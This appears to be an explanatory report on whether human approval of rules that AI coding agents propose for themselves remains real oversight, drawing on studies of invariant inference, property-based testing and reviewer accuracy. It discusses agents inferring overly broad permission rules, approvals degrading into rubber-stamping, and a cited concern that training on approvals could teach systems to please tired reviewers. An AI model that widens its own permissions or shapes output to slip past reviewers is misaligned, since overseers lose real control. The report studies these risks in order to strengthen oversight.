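# When AI agents propose their own constraints: does human approval remain real oversight?

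## How an agent proposes rules and a human approves them

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step work, such as editing code, running commands or sending messages. To limit what an agent does, a person can approve each action as it comes up or write rules in advance in a settings file. The agent can also draft the rules itself. It studies a codebase, a log of past approvals or a company's documents, infers conventions that nobody wrote down, and asks a person to confirm them as constraints on its later work.

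Having the agent propose rules saves labour, since most working rules are unwritten and few people have time to write them out. But the agent is then drafting its own constraints, and the person's answer is the only outside check. It therefore matters how much that answer changes which rules take effect. If the same rules would have taken effect whatever the person thought of them, the approval is recorded as a decision even though nobody decided anything.

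An invariant is a condition that should always hold. A proposed rule is a constraint that the agent has inferred and submitted to a person, the reviewer, but that is not yet in force. Ratification is the reviewer's decision to accept, change or reject the proposal, and it gives the rule its authority. An accepted rule becomes a standing rule, which settles future cases without a new decision. A restricting rule forbids or requires something of the agent, while a permitting rule lets the agent act without asking.

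### Four proposals from a billing repository

Suppose a company lets an agent work on its billing software. The agent can read the code, the tests, several years of order records and a log of the commands that developers have approved. It comes back with four proposals:

- (A) A refund never exceeds the original charge.
- (B) An order number has eight digits.
- (C) The system applies discounts after tax.
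- (D) Any command that starts with "python" may run without asking.

Proposal A is sound because the company intends it. Proposal B only happens to fit the existing data. Numbering began at 10,000,000 and has not yet reached 100,000,000, so every order number on file has eight digits. A check built on B would start rejecting valid orders once the numbers reach nine digits.

Proposal C describes a bug that is now consistent enough to look like policy. The company meant to take discounts off before tax, but years ago a programmer put the two steps in the wrong order. On a $100 item with a $20 voucher and 10% tax, the customer should pay $88 but pays $90. A percentage discount gives the same total in either order, which is one reason such a bug can survive for years.

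Proposal D is the only one of the four rules that grants a permission. Developers had approved many commands of the form "python, then the name of a test script", and the agent generalised from them. But Python is an interpreter, so it runs whatever program it receives, including one that deletes the customer database. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 43% of active command-line users of its coding agent had created such interpreter rules by hand, and calls the rules essentially equivalent to allowing any command. A code change to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, includes an instruction to the model not to request a prefix as broad as "python3" (*fix(core) Request Rule guidance tweak (#10598)*, in a copy of the source outside OpenAI's own site).

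A good reviewer would accept A and refuse or rewrite the other three.

### The loop, step by step

The process is a loop of seven steps. The agent observes, infers a candidate rule, words it and asks the person about it; the person answers; software enforces the rule; and the answer shapes what the agent proposes or asks next. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that follows most of these steps. The agent records approvals and denials of its proposed actions, corrections to its output, revisions to its plans, and how carefully the developer reviews changes. From these records it infers how much supervision the developer wants.

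A rule's wording matters because the reviewer judges the text and the software later applies it. *AgentGuard* (2026), which derives rules from records of coding agents' mistakes, gives each rule five parts: when it applies, what the agent must not do, any exceptions (the "unless" part), what to do instead, and at which stage of the work. Rule A might then read, "When changing refund code, do not allow a refund above the original charge; instead, stop and send the case to a person." Writing rule B in the same form exposes its weakness, because someone has to decide what belongs under "unless" and the order records contain no exceptions to copy.

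A system can also record where a rule came from. In *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026), a new rule starts from a human's code review comment, provided the comment points to a general kind of mistake and not a one-off typo. The system then records the rule's origin, scope, constraint, rationale and date. An origin field would help the billing reviewer. If A traces back to a finance manager's comment and C only to the code, the two proposals deserve different amounts of trust, even if they look alike on the screen.

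In Hedwig's demonstration, a developer types "never write to files under config/prod/", and Hedwig displays its interpretation for confirmation before storing it. Because the developer wrote the rule, checking that interpretation is easier than the task of the billing reviewer, who sees both the rule and its wording for the first time.

Hedwig enforces hard constraints by checking them in a program outside the language model, so the model's reasoning cannot override them. It puts softer guidance in the model's prompt, which influences the model's work but does not guarantee compliance.

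In the last step, Hedwig feeds each decision into a small statistical model that estimates when to check in with the developer. Three denials on one file raise the scrutiny there, and five approvals on another lower it in future sessions. The developer can inspect and revoke what Hedwig has learned, but Hedwig makes these adjustments without asking for approval first. An approval therefore settles the current matter and also counts as evidence that similar matters need less attention. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend this concern to model training. They argue that if AI developers treat approvals as a sign of success, training can favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, so the system learns from tired reviewers to produce what suits them. They present this as a risk and have not measured it.

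### Why the agent needs a person's answer

Inferring a rule from code and records works well when what has happened matches what ought to happen, as with Proposal A. Proposal C is harder to judge because the code, the invoices and very likely the tests all support it, even though they only show what has happened.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured something close to this. A regression test checks that software still behaves as it did before a change. The researchers took 145 past code changes from three open-source projects, inserted faults that the projects' own tests missed, and had a language model write new tests from the faulty code. They then ran each test on both the faulty and the correct version. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the generated tests passed on the faulty code and would fail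 as soon as somebody repaired it. Only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed the fault. The study used tests and artificial faults and involved no reviewer, so it gives no rate for proposals like C. It does show the mechanism, in which a model treats the behaviour it observes as the expected behaviour.

*CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this loop in which a machine does the checking instead of a human. An agent looks for security holes, and whenever it judges a piece of code safe, it writes the assumption behind that judgement into the code as an invariant. A fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of unusual inputs, then tries to break the invariant. If it succeeds, either the code has a real flaw or the invariant was wrong, and a language model decides which. The system found 22 new vulnerabilities in open-source projects.

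The method suits security because some events, such as a program reading memory outside its bounds, are faults whatever the owner intended. Whether a billing rule is right depends on what the company wants. No input will violate C, because the code does apply discounts after tax. A fuzzer could break B by feeding the system a nine-digit order number, but a person would still have to say whether the company wants nine-digit order numbers.

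Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. In one of his examples, a user asks for code that finds the shared elements of two lists, and a system called TiCoder asks whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. The user says no, so the result should contain no repeats. This answer is useful because it supplies a requirement that was in neither the request nor the candidate code, and it changes which programs remain candidates.

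In a company, though, "the user" is several people, and asking one of them reveals what the firm intended only if that person knows. The developer who receives proposal C may not know how the firm meant to treat tax, while an accountant could answer at once.

### Approving an action, a plan or a rule

Much of the available evidence concerns approval of single actions and only partly applies to rules. A person who approves one run of a test script can see everything they are approving. A plan covers several steps towards one task, and approval lapses when the task ends. A rule covers an open-ended class of cases, most of which do not exist yet, so to judge D properly, the reviewer has to imagine commands that nobody has typed.

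Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code reject 3% of requests to run a command and 39% of plans, so how people respond to one kind of request may be a poor guide to how they respond to another. The difference doesn't show that users check plans thirteen times as carefully, since they may reject a sound plan simply because they want something else.

Some tools also ask the user to approve a single command and a standing rule on the same screen. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex may suggest a rule while asking for approval of a single command, and once the user adds a command to the allow list, future runs can skip the prompt. A reviewer in a hurry to get one script running can therefore approve many later commands too.

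Some rules, however, leave each decision for later. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds set rules for an agent's everyday actions, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. An "ask" rule has the form of a standing rule, but the person still has to decide every case.

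*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes a human as a gate if the process can't produce anything without their approval, and as a switch if they can interrupt a process that otherwise runs by itself. It also describes a person who sets limits before the system operates and can revise them based on what happens. The billing reviewer is a gate for the rule but has only set limits in advance for everything the rule later covers. Once the reviewer approves D, the agent can run the command that deletes the database without further approval.

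Whether a rule proposed by an agent still counts as a human decision depends on what happened when the human approved it. In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of a business that decides in advance which payment cards to accept. The software only applies the rule, so the decision was the human's. That seems right if a manager drew up the list, but it is much less clear if an agent drew it up and the manager approved it with little review.

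### When a yes is a rubber stamp

In an example from its work on recruitment, the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who can see every candidate's answers. The manager reads the answers of candidates a tool has marked green, but barely glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button. Baum and Laux similarly argue that a compulsory sign-off remains a gate however routine it becomes, but that a person who signs without judgement is not overseeing anything. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight" and recommends explicit tests of whether reviewers have the power to review.

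Rubber-stamping is approval that the reviewer would have given whether or not the proposal was sound. We can test an approval of A by asking whether the same reviewer, in the same circumstances, would also have approved C.

This definition doesn't require the reviewer to be lazy. A conscientious developer may spend twenty minutes on C, find that the code and the invoices agree, and approve it. But if the developer had no way to learn what the company intended, they would have approved C whether or not it matched that intention. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) names four conditions for effective oversight: causal power, epistemic access (roughly, being able to know what matters), self-control and fitting intentions. This developer lacks only epistemic access. Other reviewers fail through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's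 suggestion instead of checking for themselves, or through approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with many similar requests.

A high approval rate can result from careful review as well as from rubber-stamping. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and notes that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If three of 100 proposals are wrong, a perfect reviewer who refuses those three and a careless one who refuses three at random both approve 97%.

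Two other figures distinguish the perfect reviewer from the careless one. The catch rate is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound proposals rejected. A change that removes the fault counts as a rejection of the original wording. The perfect reviewer has a catch rate of 100% and a false rejection rate of zero, while the careless reviewer averages 3% on both. When the two rates are equal, whether a proposal is rejected doesn't depend on whether it is sound.

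Suppose 20 of 100 proposed rules are wrong. A reviewer who rejects 90% of the wrong rules and 10% of the sound ones approves 72 sound rules and 2 wrong ones, so under 3% of the rules in force are wrong. A reviewer who rejects 10% of all proposals regardless of quality approves 72 sound rules and 18 wrong ones, so 20% of the rules in force are wrong, the same share as if the reviewer had approved everything.

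Real proposals aren't labelled as right or wrong, so an organisation that wants to know its reviewers' catch rate may have to plant seeded faults, which are deliberately wrong proposals placed among real ones. The measured rate can depend heavily on which faults it plants, because a developer who has seen what an interpreter can do might reject every rule like D but approve every rule like C.

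## How agents infer rules, and how often the rules are wrong

The billing agent made three different mistakes. It based Proposal B, the rule about eight-digit order numbers, on a coincidental pattern. In Proposal C, it mistook a bug for a rule. Proposal D is too broad, because it covers far more commands than the approvals it was based on.

A fourth mistake is omitting a needed rule, which leaves the reviewer with nothing to reject and no sign that anything is missing. Proposal A correctly limits each refund to the original charge, but two $60 refunds on a $100 purchase would both comply. The agent should also have proposed limiting the total refunded on an order to that charge.

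The mistakes an agent makes depend largely on what it learns from. It can watch a program run, read the code and its documentation, or study records of what people have done and allowed.

### Learning from program runs

Daikon, which dates from the late 1990s, is the best-known tool for inferring invariants from program runs. *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, by Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, describes the method. The method needs a program and a set of inputs to run it on, usually the existing test suite. Daikon adds code that records the variables' values whenever the program enters or leaves a procedure.

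The tool then works through a fixed list of templates. A variable may be constant, stay within a range or always exceed another variable; a list may be sorted or contain a particular value. It also applies the templates to derived quantities, such as the length or sum of a list. It tests each candidate against the recorded values, drops it at the first contradiction, and outputs the candidates that remain.

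A handful of values will satisfy many templates by chance, so Ernst and colleagues added a filter to remove rules that are likely to be coincidences. Suppose the recorded values of x fall within a range of r whole numbers that includes zero, but x was never zero. If every value in the range were equally likely, the probability of missing zero in v observations would be (1 − 1/r)^v. The tool reports "x is never zero" only if this probability is below a chosen limit. When r is 10, the probability is 12% after 20 observations, which is too high for a 1% limit, and about 0.003% after 100.

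The filter can't make up for tests that are all alike. Ernst and colleagues ran a program that adds up a list of numbers on 100 random lists, each 7 to 13 items long. The tool found the intended invariant, that the result equals the sum of the list. It also reported that the list always has between 7 and 13 items, which describes the test data and not the program. They then ran the program on another 100 lists with much more varied lengths and values. At the start and end of the program, the tool no longer reported the false limits on length, only the true statement that a length is never negative. Inside the loop, it still reported a maximum length of 35.

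Proposal B could arise the same way. Suppose the billing tests create 50 orders, numbered from 10,000,000 up. Daikon would probably report a numeric range, which an agent might word as "an order number has eight digits". Adding 400,000 real orders wouldn't contradict the rule and would make it look much better supported. A chance filter counts each order as separate evidence, but the numbers all come from one counter, so together they establish only that the counter hasn't reached nine digits. A single test that sets the counter to 100,000,000 would eliminate B.

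On real software, most of the invariants Daikon reported were wrong or irrelevant. Hellendoorn, Polozov and colleagues (2019), in *Are My Invariants Valid?*, ran it on large open-source projects and sampled 35 methods (named blocks of code) with nearly 500 inferred invariants. Two raters read the surrounding code and judged 30% of the invariants valid, 40% incorrect and 30% irrelevant to the method. The researchers had already removed invariants about system constants, which made up over a fifth of the original output.

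One of the incorrect invariants concerned a method that adds a number to a counter. Daikon inferred that the counter is always zero before the method runs. The test suite called the method many times, but only once on each counter, so it never tested the method on a counter that was already above zero.

These figures are out of date as a measure of what agents can do. Daikon infers rules only from values, whereas a language model can infer from the method name "Increment" that people will call the method more than once. But an agent that infers rules from order records or logs has the same problem whenever the records are all alike.

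### Reading the code and its documentation

In property-based testing, a programmer states a property that should hold for every valid input, and software generates many inputs to try to find a counterexample. A typical property is that decoding an encoded message returns the original. Finding good properties is the hard part. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) gave that job to an agent.

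Their agent is a set of written instructions for Claude Code. Given the name of a Python file, module or function, it reads the source code, the documentation and any other code that uses the target. It then proposes properties, writes a test for each and runs the tests. When a test fails, the agent decides whether the program or the test is wrong. It revises and reruns the test if the test is wrong, and writes a bug report if the program is. The instructions limit it to properties with strong support in the documentation, the comments or the way other code uses the target.

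The agent, running Claude Opus 4.1, produced 984 bug reports on 100 Python packages. A language model scored the reports, and two of the researchers checked 50 drawn at random from the top-scoring 80%. They judged 56% to be valid bugs (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%) but would have sent only 32% to the maintainers. A revised scoring system gave full marks to 21 reports, of which 18 were valid.

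Each bug report records a disagreement between an inferred property and the program, so the 56% is the share of reported disagreements in which the program was wrong. Properties that agreed with the program never led to a report, and the study didn't measure how many of them were right.

Some of the wrong reports were based on sensible evidence. The agent expected the Requests library's LookupDict object to behave like a Python dictionary because of its name and because it is technically a kind of dictionary, but a maintainer had already explained in 2022 that it wasn't meant to. The agent also inferred that a function for calculating Easter should always return a Sunday. When it didn't, the researchers thought the failure convincing enough to report. The maintainers replied that the function was behaving as intended because it also handles a different calendar, though they agreed that this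 was confusing.

The agent did better with NumPy, a widely used numerical library. It inferred that random numbers from a certain probability distribution can't be negative and found that NumPy produced some that were, and the maintainers accepted a fix. That rule can be checked mathematically, whereas only the maintainers could say what LookupDict was for. Company rules, such as whether a discount is applied before tax, usually depend on what people intended, as in the LookupDict case.

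In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten programs, including databases and compilers. It wrote 2,352 tests, which produced 627 distinct failures. Two of the researchers classified a random sample of 30 failures and found that 9 revealed real faults (30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 48%).

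The two studies counted different things, so the drop from 56% to 30% doesn't mean that newer models infer worse properties. Maaz and colleagues counted reports that the agent had decided to file, after a language model had removed the weakest fifth. Naziri and colleagues counted every distinct failure when they ran the finished tests, and their programs were harder to test.

They also ran a longer search for bugs, in which a language model discarded likely false alarms and the researchers read and reproduced each remaining candidate before reporting it. Maintainers had confirmed 109 of the 180 reports and rejected 3, with 68 still pending. They had therefore confirmed 97% of the reports they had decided on, although the pending ones may turn out differently. Much of the improvement over 30% must come from the filtering, part of which people did.

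The source of a property matters as much as its success rate. Naziri and colleagues traced a sample of 500 tests and estimated that 78% of properties came from documentation and 14% from code. Documentation can reveal errors that a program makes consistently. For example, the manual for the job scheduler cronie explains how to run a job every second day of the week, starting on Sunday. The agent turned this into a test and found that one of cronie's programs also listed a run on Monday. An agent that had learned only from the program's output might have treated the Monday run as normal.

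For the two engines that serve language models, only 56% of the properties came from documentation and 38% came from code. A company's internal billing software may well have less documentation than any of these programs, so an agent working on it would have to rely more on code. If the company has written policies, the agent can use those too, and Amazon offers a tool that extracts rules from such documents.

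### What agents leave out

To measure how often an agent misses rules, researchers must know in advance which rules it should find. For *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 bugs, each violating a documented property, in 40 Python libraries. They gave an agent the documentation and the faulty library and asked it to write tests that would fail because of the bugs. A test counted only if it failed with the bug and passed without it.

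The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 83.4% of the bugs, and the newer Opus 4.8 found 81.2%. The weakest of the nine models found 42.1%. No model found every bug in more than 67% of the 100 problems. The researchers had dropped or redesigned problems that two reference models solved completely, so agents would probably miss a smaller share of ordinary properties.

The wording of the request greatly affected how many bugs Opus 4.8 found. When asked simply to write a test that fails, it found 39.3% of the bugs, because it usually stopped after exposing one. The rate rose to 81%, and nearly all of that improvement came from telling it to use property-based testing and cover the whole documented specification. An agent told to "suggest some rules" for the billing system might likewise stop at four when it could have found more.

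In a sample of failures to find a bug under the fuller instructions, 31% came from tests that discarded the inputs that would have triggered the bug, and another 31% came from tests that tried the wrong range of values. In these cases, the agent may have had the right rule but applied it too narrowly.

Naziri and colleagues saw something similar with a function in PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. The agent reported a failure on one type of input, but its final test no longer generated that input. Someone reading only the final test would not learn that the agent had removed it.

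### Learning from what people approved

A log of approvals records which actions came up and how a person answered, but not what the person intended. The agent has to guess the policy behind the answers. The rules it infers often grant permission, so a mistake tends to give the agent too much freedom.

Claude Code has a built-in command for this, /fewer-permission-prompts, which Masaoka (2026) describes in *I tried having Claude Code organize the commands I always manually approve*. It reads the records of up to 50 recent sessions and counts shell commands and calls to external tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to other software. It keeps only read-only actions, then removes those that Claude Code already allows and those that could run arbitrary programs. From the rest, it lists up to 20 actions that occurred at least three times and adds them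 to the project's settings file.

In Masaoka's trial, the command examined 617 calls and produced four rules, all of which allowed the agent to look up documentation. It left out "python3" because that can run any program, and "rm" because it deletes files. Proposal D would therefore have failed the check, no matter how often the developers had approved Python commands.

Here a fixed list of exclusions prevents the most dangerous overly broad rules, and frequency of use only decides among the remaining actions. Three uses are weak evidence that a user wants a standing rule, but that weakness matters less when the rule can only permit reading. Rules can still be too broad in scope, because the command counts sessions from all of a user's projects, and Masaoka notes that tools used elsewhere can appear as candidates for the current project. A lookup that is harmless in a hobby project may be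 unwelcome in a client's confidential codebase.

Hedwig, the coding agent that adjusts how often it checks in, learns from a wider range of behaviour. In Shukla and colleagues' design, a statistical model scores each proposed action using 13 features, including the size of the change, earlier approvals and denials, whether the change affects security, and how confident the language model is. In their demonstration, an action scoring above 0.90 goes ahead silently, one between 0.20 and 0.90 goes ahead with a note for later inspection, and one below 0.20 requires an answer from the developer. Hedwig mostly learns numerical weights, which are harder to review than a sentence such as "ask before changing the tax code".

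Before building Hedwig, Shukla and colleagues surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, 13 of whom worried about subtle bugs getting through review. They have not yet run a formal user study. To test Hedwig, they invented approval histories for a cautious and a permissive developer, then had the agent carry out two small programming tasks involving 11 file changes. A language model judged which changes each developer would want to see. With the cautious history, Hedwig asked about all four changes the language model had picked and two others. With the permissive history, it asked four questions that the language model judged unnecessary. This single run with simulated developers shows that Hedwig responds to different histories, but not that it learns what real developers want.

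One of Hedwig's shortcuts is to infer that developers would like fewer check-ins if they approve at least 90% of actions. Users of Claude Code approve more than 90% of permission prompts, so many of them would meet this threshold. But it is hard to tell from such a history whether they trust the agent or have stopped reading the prompts.

Organisations faced a related problem long before they had AI agents. Role mining is a family of methods for inferring job roles from the permissions employees already have. The input is a table with a row for each employee, a column for each permission, and a mark wherever an employee has a permission. An algorithm finds groups of permissions that tend to occur together and proposes each group as a role. The goal is usually to reproduce the table with as few roles as possible.

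Suppose six people in the billing department can view invoices and issue refunds. Four of them can also approve refunds, because a manager gave them temporary access during a staff shortage and nobody withdrew it. Role mining could propose a role with all three permissions. The role would fit the table perfectly, but it would turn an administrative mistake into a rule by letting one person both issue and approve a refund, which the company may never have meant to allow permanently. If the algorithm tolerates small mismatches to produce fewer roles, it may also put the other two employees in the same role and give them a permission they never had, which is an error of excessive breadth.

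### Why more tests remove B but not C

A method like Daikon's starts with many candidate rules and removes those that the recorded runs contradict, so adding runs can only shorten the list. An accidental regularity is false for some input that the program could handle, and a test with that input removes it. More tests of the same kind may never include that input, so 400,000 ordinary orders do less to test B than one order with a nine-digit number.

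Hellendoorn and colleagues used this principle to find false invariants automatically. They ran 100 random samples of a test suite, each containing a tenth of the tests, and compared the invariants inferred from each sample. If the invariant inferred from one sample is that a function's result is always at least 1, but a test in another sample returns 0, that invariant is false. This works only if some test produces the 0.

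No run can contradict Proposal C, because it describes what the program does on every order. The correct rule is that discounts come off before tax, which would make the total in the earlier voucher example $88. The program charges $90, so the method rejects the correct rule, and more testing only makes the agent more certain of the wrong one.

To identify C as a mistake, the agent needs evidence that doesn't come from the program's behaviour, such as a written tax policy or a test for which somebody worked out the right total by hand. With such a policy, an agent like the one Maaz and colleagues built could infer the correct rule, test it and report the disagreement. Somebody would still have to confirm that the policy is up to date.

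In a case from Luo and colleagues, a security agent inferred a wrong rule from a mistake in the code. The agent was examining gpsd, a program that processes satellite navigation data. The code reserved space for 184 satellites, and the agent inferred that a receiver never reports more than that. The rule was useful at first because it exposed several places where the program failed to enforce its own limit. Later, an input above 184 turned out to be legitimate, since one type of receiver can report up to 230 satellites, and the developers raised the limit. Recognizing that the program should accept such values required knowledge of the receivers, because testing could show only that the values were possible.

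Testing proposals before a person sees them also changes the mix of errors. Suppose an agent has 100 candidates, of which 60 are sound, 30 are accidental regularities like B and 10 are bugs like C. Good tests remove 27 of the accidental regularities and nothing else. The reviewer then receives 73 proposals, of which 13 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 40% to 18%. But 10 of those 13 errors are bugs that the code appears to support as rules, compared with 10 of 40 before testing.

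Rules that are too broad need a different kind of check. D would allow some commands that nobody should run even as a test, so a fixed exclusion or a search through the commands it matches is more useful. Finding omissions requires a separate list of what the rules should cover, such as the headings of a refund policy.

### What share of proposals is right

The published success rates range from 30% to 97%, mainly because the researchers counted different things and filtered them to different degrees.

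| Source | What people judged | Filtering beforehand | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellendoorn and colleagues | Daikon's invariants | Invariants about system constants removed | 30% |
| Naziri and colleagues | Failures of the agent's finished tests | The agent's own revisions | 30% |
| Maaz and colleagues | The agent's bug reports | The agent's own review; lowest-scoring fifth removed | 56% |
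| Maaz and colleagues | Bug reports with full marks | The agent's own review; strict scoring by a language model | 86% |
| Naziri and colleagues | Filed reports that maintainers had decided on | Review by a language model, then by the researchers | 97% |

Except for the Daikon figure, these rates cover only cases where the program violated an inferred property. An agent proposing rules for ratification would also submit the many properties that the program satisfies. The numbers from Naziri and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the error rate for the whole set. If 70% of the 627 failures were false alarms, that makes about 440 false alarms. Even if each came from a different test, they would affect only 19% of the 2,352 tests, leaving 81% with no known mistake.

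That 81% probably overestimates the share of sound rules. A test that agrees with the program may have captured a bug, and the programs in the study mostly had good manuals. On the other hand, some of the false alarms may have come from unsuitable test inputs rather than a wrong property. Where documentation is thin and the rules depend on what a company wants, the 56% from Maaz and colleagues is a better guide, even though it comes from an older model and was counted differently.

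A realistic working estimate is therefore that 50% to 80% of the rules an agent infers from code and documentation are correct, so a reviewer who receives 100 such proposals should expect 20 to 50 wrong ones. This is a judgement based on tests of open-source software, since none of these studies measured the accuracy of business rules submitted for approval. Heavy filtering could raise the share of correct proposals above 80%, but it would also leave out more good rules. Neither Masaoka's single trial nor Hedwig's simulated developers provide a usable error rate for rules that permit actions and are learned from approval logs.

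## How accurately people judge a proposed rule

If 20 to 50 of every 100 rules that an agent infers are wrong, the value of human approval depends largely on how many of those the reviewer would reject. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people judged machine-written conditions about small programs. These conditions resemble restricting rules such as Proposals A and B, but no agent asked the participants to approve them, and the participants' answers didn't put any of them into effect.

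### Judging a language model's assertions

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that checks a condition while a program runs and raises an error if it is false. The assertions in this study described what should be true when a function finishes.

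The researchers chose 26 short functions from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises for testing language models. For each function, they picked one correct and one incorrect assertion that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 had written for an earlier study. An assertion was incorrect if it would raise an error in at least one case where the function was working properly. Each participant saw ten functions, each with its documentation and one assertion, and judged whether the assertion was correct, assuming the code was correct.

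Like Proposal B, the incorrect assertions would therefore reject valid cases. None resembled Proposal C, because the code had no bug for an assertion to copy.

Participants correctly judged 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, about what they would have achieved by tossing a coin. They rejected incorrect assertions almost twice as often as correct ones (49% versus 26%), so they weren't rubber-stamping, but they still missed about half of the errors.

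Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 and did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so a team couldn't find its bad approvals by rechecking the ones its reviewers felt unsure about. Time was a slightly better clue, since participants who spotted an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average and those who accepted one took 97. Longer checking may have exposed the error, or people who already suspected one may have kept looking.

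Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience, Python skill or practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy. They had designed the experiment to study the effect of explanations, and the gap between correct and incorrect assertions surprised them. An unplanned finding needs more support than a planned one, but older experiments support this one by showing a similar gap.

### An error that one in ten noticed

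The gap was widest for a function called "common". It takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. Given [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], it returns [2, 3].

The incorrect assertion builds its own list and compares it with the function's result. It goes through the first input list, keeps each value that also appears in the second input list and occurs exactly once in the result, and sorts the kept values. The "exactly once" condition never removes anything, though it appears to deal with repeats. It counts occurrences in the result, where every value already occurs only once.

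Suppose the first list is [1, 1, 2] and the second is [1, 4]. The function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion keeps both 1s from the first list, so it compares [1, 1] with [1] and raises an error.

Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion identified it as incorrect, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it. About 14 people judged each assertion on average, so figures for a single function are rough. Many participants may have missed the error because the wrong assertion passes both examples in the function's documentation. One example contains a repeated number, but it is in the second list, where it doesn't make the assertion fail. Someone checking Proposal B against existing orders would likewise see it pass.

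The correct assertion for "common" also has a weakness. It requires every returned value to be in both lists, and the result to be sorted and free of repeats, so a broken function that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. Kaufman and Murali counted it as correct because it never rejects a proper result, just as Proposal A is sound even though it doesn't limit the total refunded. Participants rated how fully each correct assertion described its function, and their ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with the assertions' measured ability to detect bugs.

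### How people checked

To find out how programmers reach these judgements, Kaufman and Murali asked ten more to think aloud while judging assertions for five of the functions. Participants used five strategies, and many combined several: comparing the assertion with the function clause by clause, tracing its logic step by step, trying an example that passed, trying an example that failed, and relying on intuition.

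Comparing an assertion's clauses with the documentation works well when a requirement is missing. One wrong assertion left out the condition that all the inputs must be integers, and 75% of the main group caught the error. The method works badly for "common" because the wrong assertion has a clause for each documented requirement (shared values, sorting and occurring once), and the error is in how the clauses are combined.

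A failing example would have exposed the error, but people seldom looked for one unless they were already suspicious. Participants judged an assertion to be wrong 29 times. Of these judgements, 18 involved a failing example, and in 14 of those 18 it confirmed a doubt they already had. Intuition played a part in 12 of the 50 judgements, and 7 of those 12 were wrong.

The ten participants got 39 of their 50 judgements right. At the main group's success rates for the same five functions, they would have got about 28 right. Having to explain their reasoning may have made them more careful, but with so few people, the difference may reflect who took part.

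An agent would probably explain its proposals in plain English, so the study's results on explanations matter here. Most of the assertions came with a comment describing what they checked. Comments didn't improve accuracy overall, and even accurate comments didn't help significantly, although participants spent about 20 seconds longer on assertions with comments.

An incomplete comment for the correct "common" assertion might include that the result is sorted but omit that it has no repeats. The odds of a correct judgement were 42% lower with incomplete comments than with accurate ones, yet participants were more confident with incomplete comments than with none (4.25 against 3.99). A reviewer who reads only an agent's summary may likewise feel sure about a rule that is stricter than the summary suggests.

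### Other kinds of rule

Staats, Hong and colleagues ran a similar test in *Understanding User Understanding* (2012), using invariants that the tool Daikon had inferred from program runs. Thirty students at two Korean universities each received a printout of one of three Java classes (small units of code) with 84 to 127 invariants, and marked each invariant as correct or incorrect. Between 65% and 83% of the invariants were correct, depending on the class and the session.

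On average, the students misjudged 9.1% to 31.7% of the correct invariants and 26.1% to 58.6% of the incorrect ones. Neither programming experience nor university grades were strongly related to accuracy. The students had only about half a minute per invariant, so they might have been more accurate with more time.

More than 80% of the students misjudged certain invariants. One concerned a stack, a pile of items where a program can reach only the top one. The function that reads the top item returns "null", meaning no value, if the stack is empty. Daikon inferred that a null result always means an empty stack, but a program can also put a null on the stack and read it back. Staats and colleagues concluded that in cases like this, the reader expects the same thing the tool inferred, and a rare case contradicts both.

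More time didn't solve the problem when Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues reused the three classes in *An Empirical Validation of Oracle Improvement* (2019). They gave 33 master's students and 6 professional developers 30 to 45 minutes to judge six assertions each. Participants had to say whether each assertion rejected valid behaviour, missed possible faults or did neither, or answer "I don't know". Only 29% of the answers were correct.

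For the assertions that rejected valid behaviour, 49% of answers said there was a fault, the same as the catch rate in Kaufman and Murali's experiment. That 49% consists of 21% that identified the actual fault and 28% that named the wrong one. Reviewers who correctly sense a problem may therefore still make a rule worse when they edit it, for example by tightening one that is already too strict.

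Proposal D, the permission to run any Python command, allows too much, which is the opposite fault from B. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested something closer to D in *STL*. They showed 62 people a small game of capture the flag and a set of rules for one team's movements. Participants had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win, at least one would lose, or no plan could follow them.

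The average score was 45%, compared with 33% for guessing among the three answers. Participants usually recognised rules that guaranteed a win, but when the rules allowed a losing plan, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Similarly, a developer might picture the agent running a test script and approve D without considering what else D permits.

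Some participants saw the rules as logical formulas, some as English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy.

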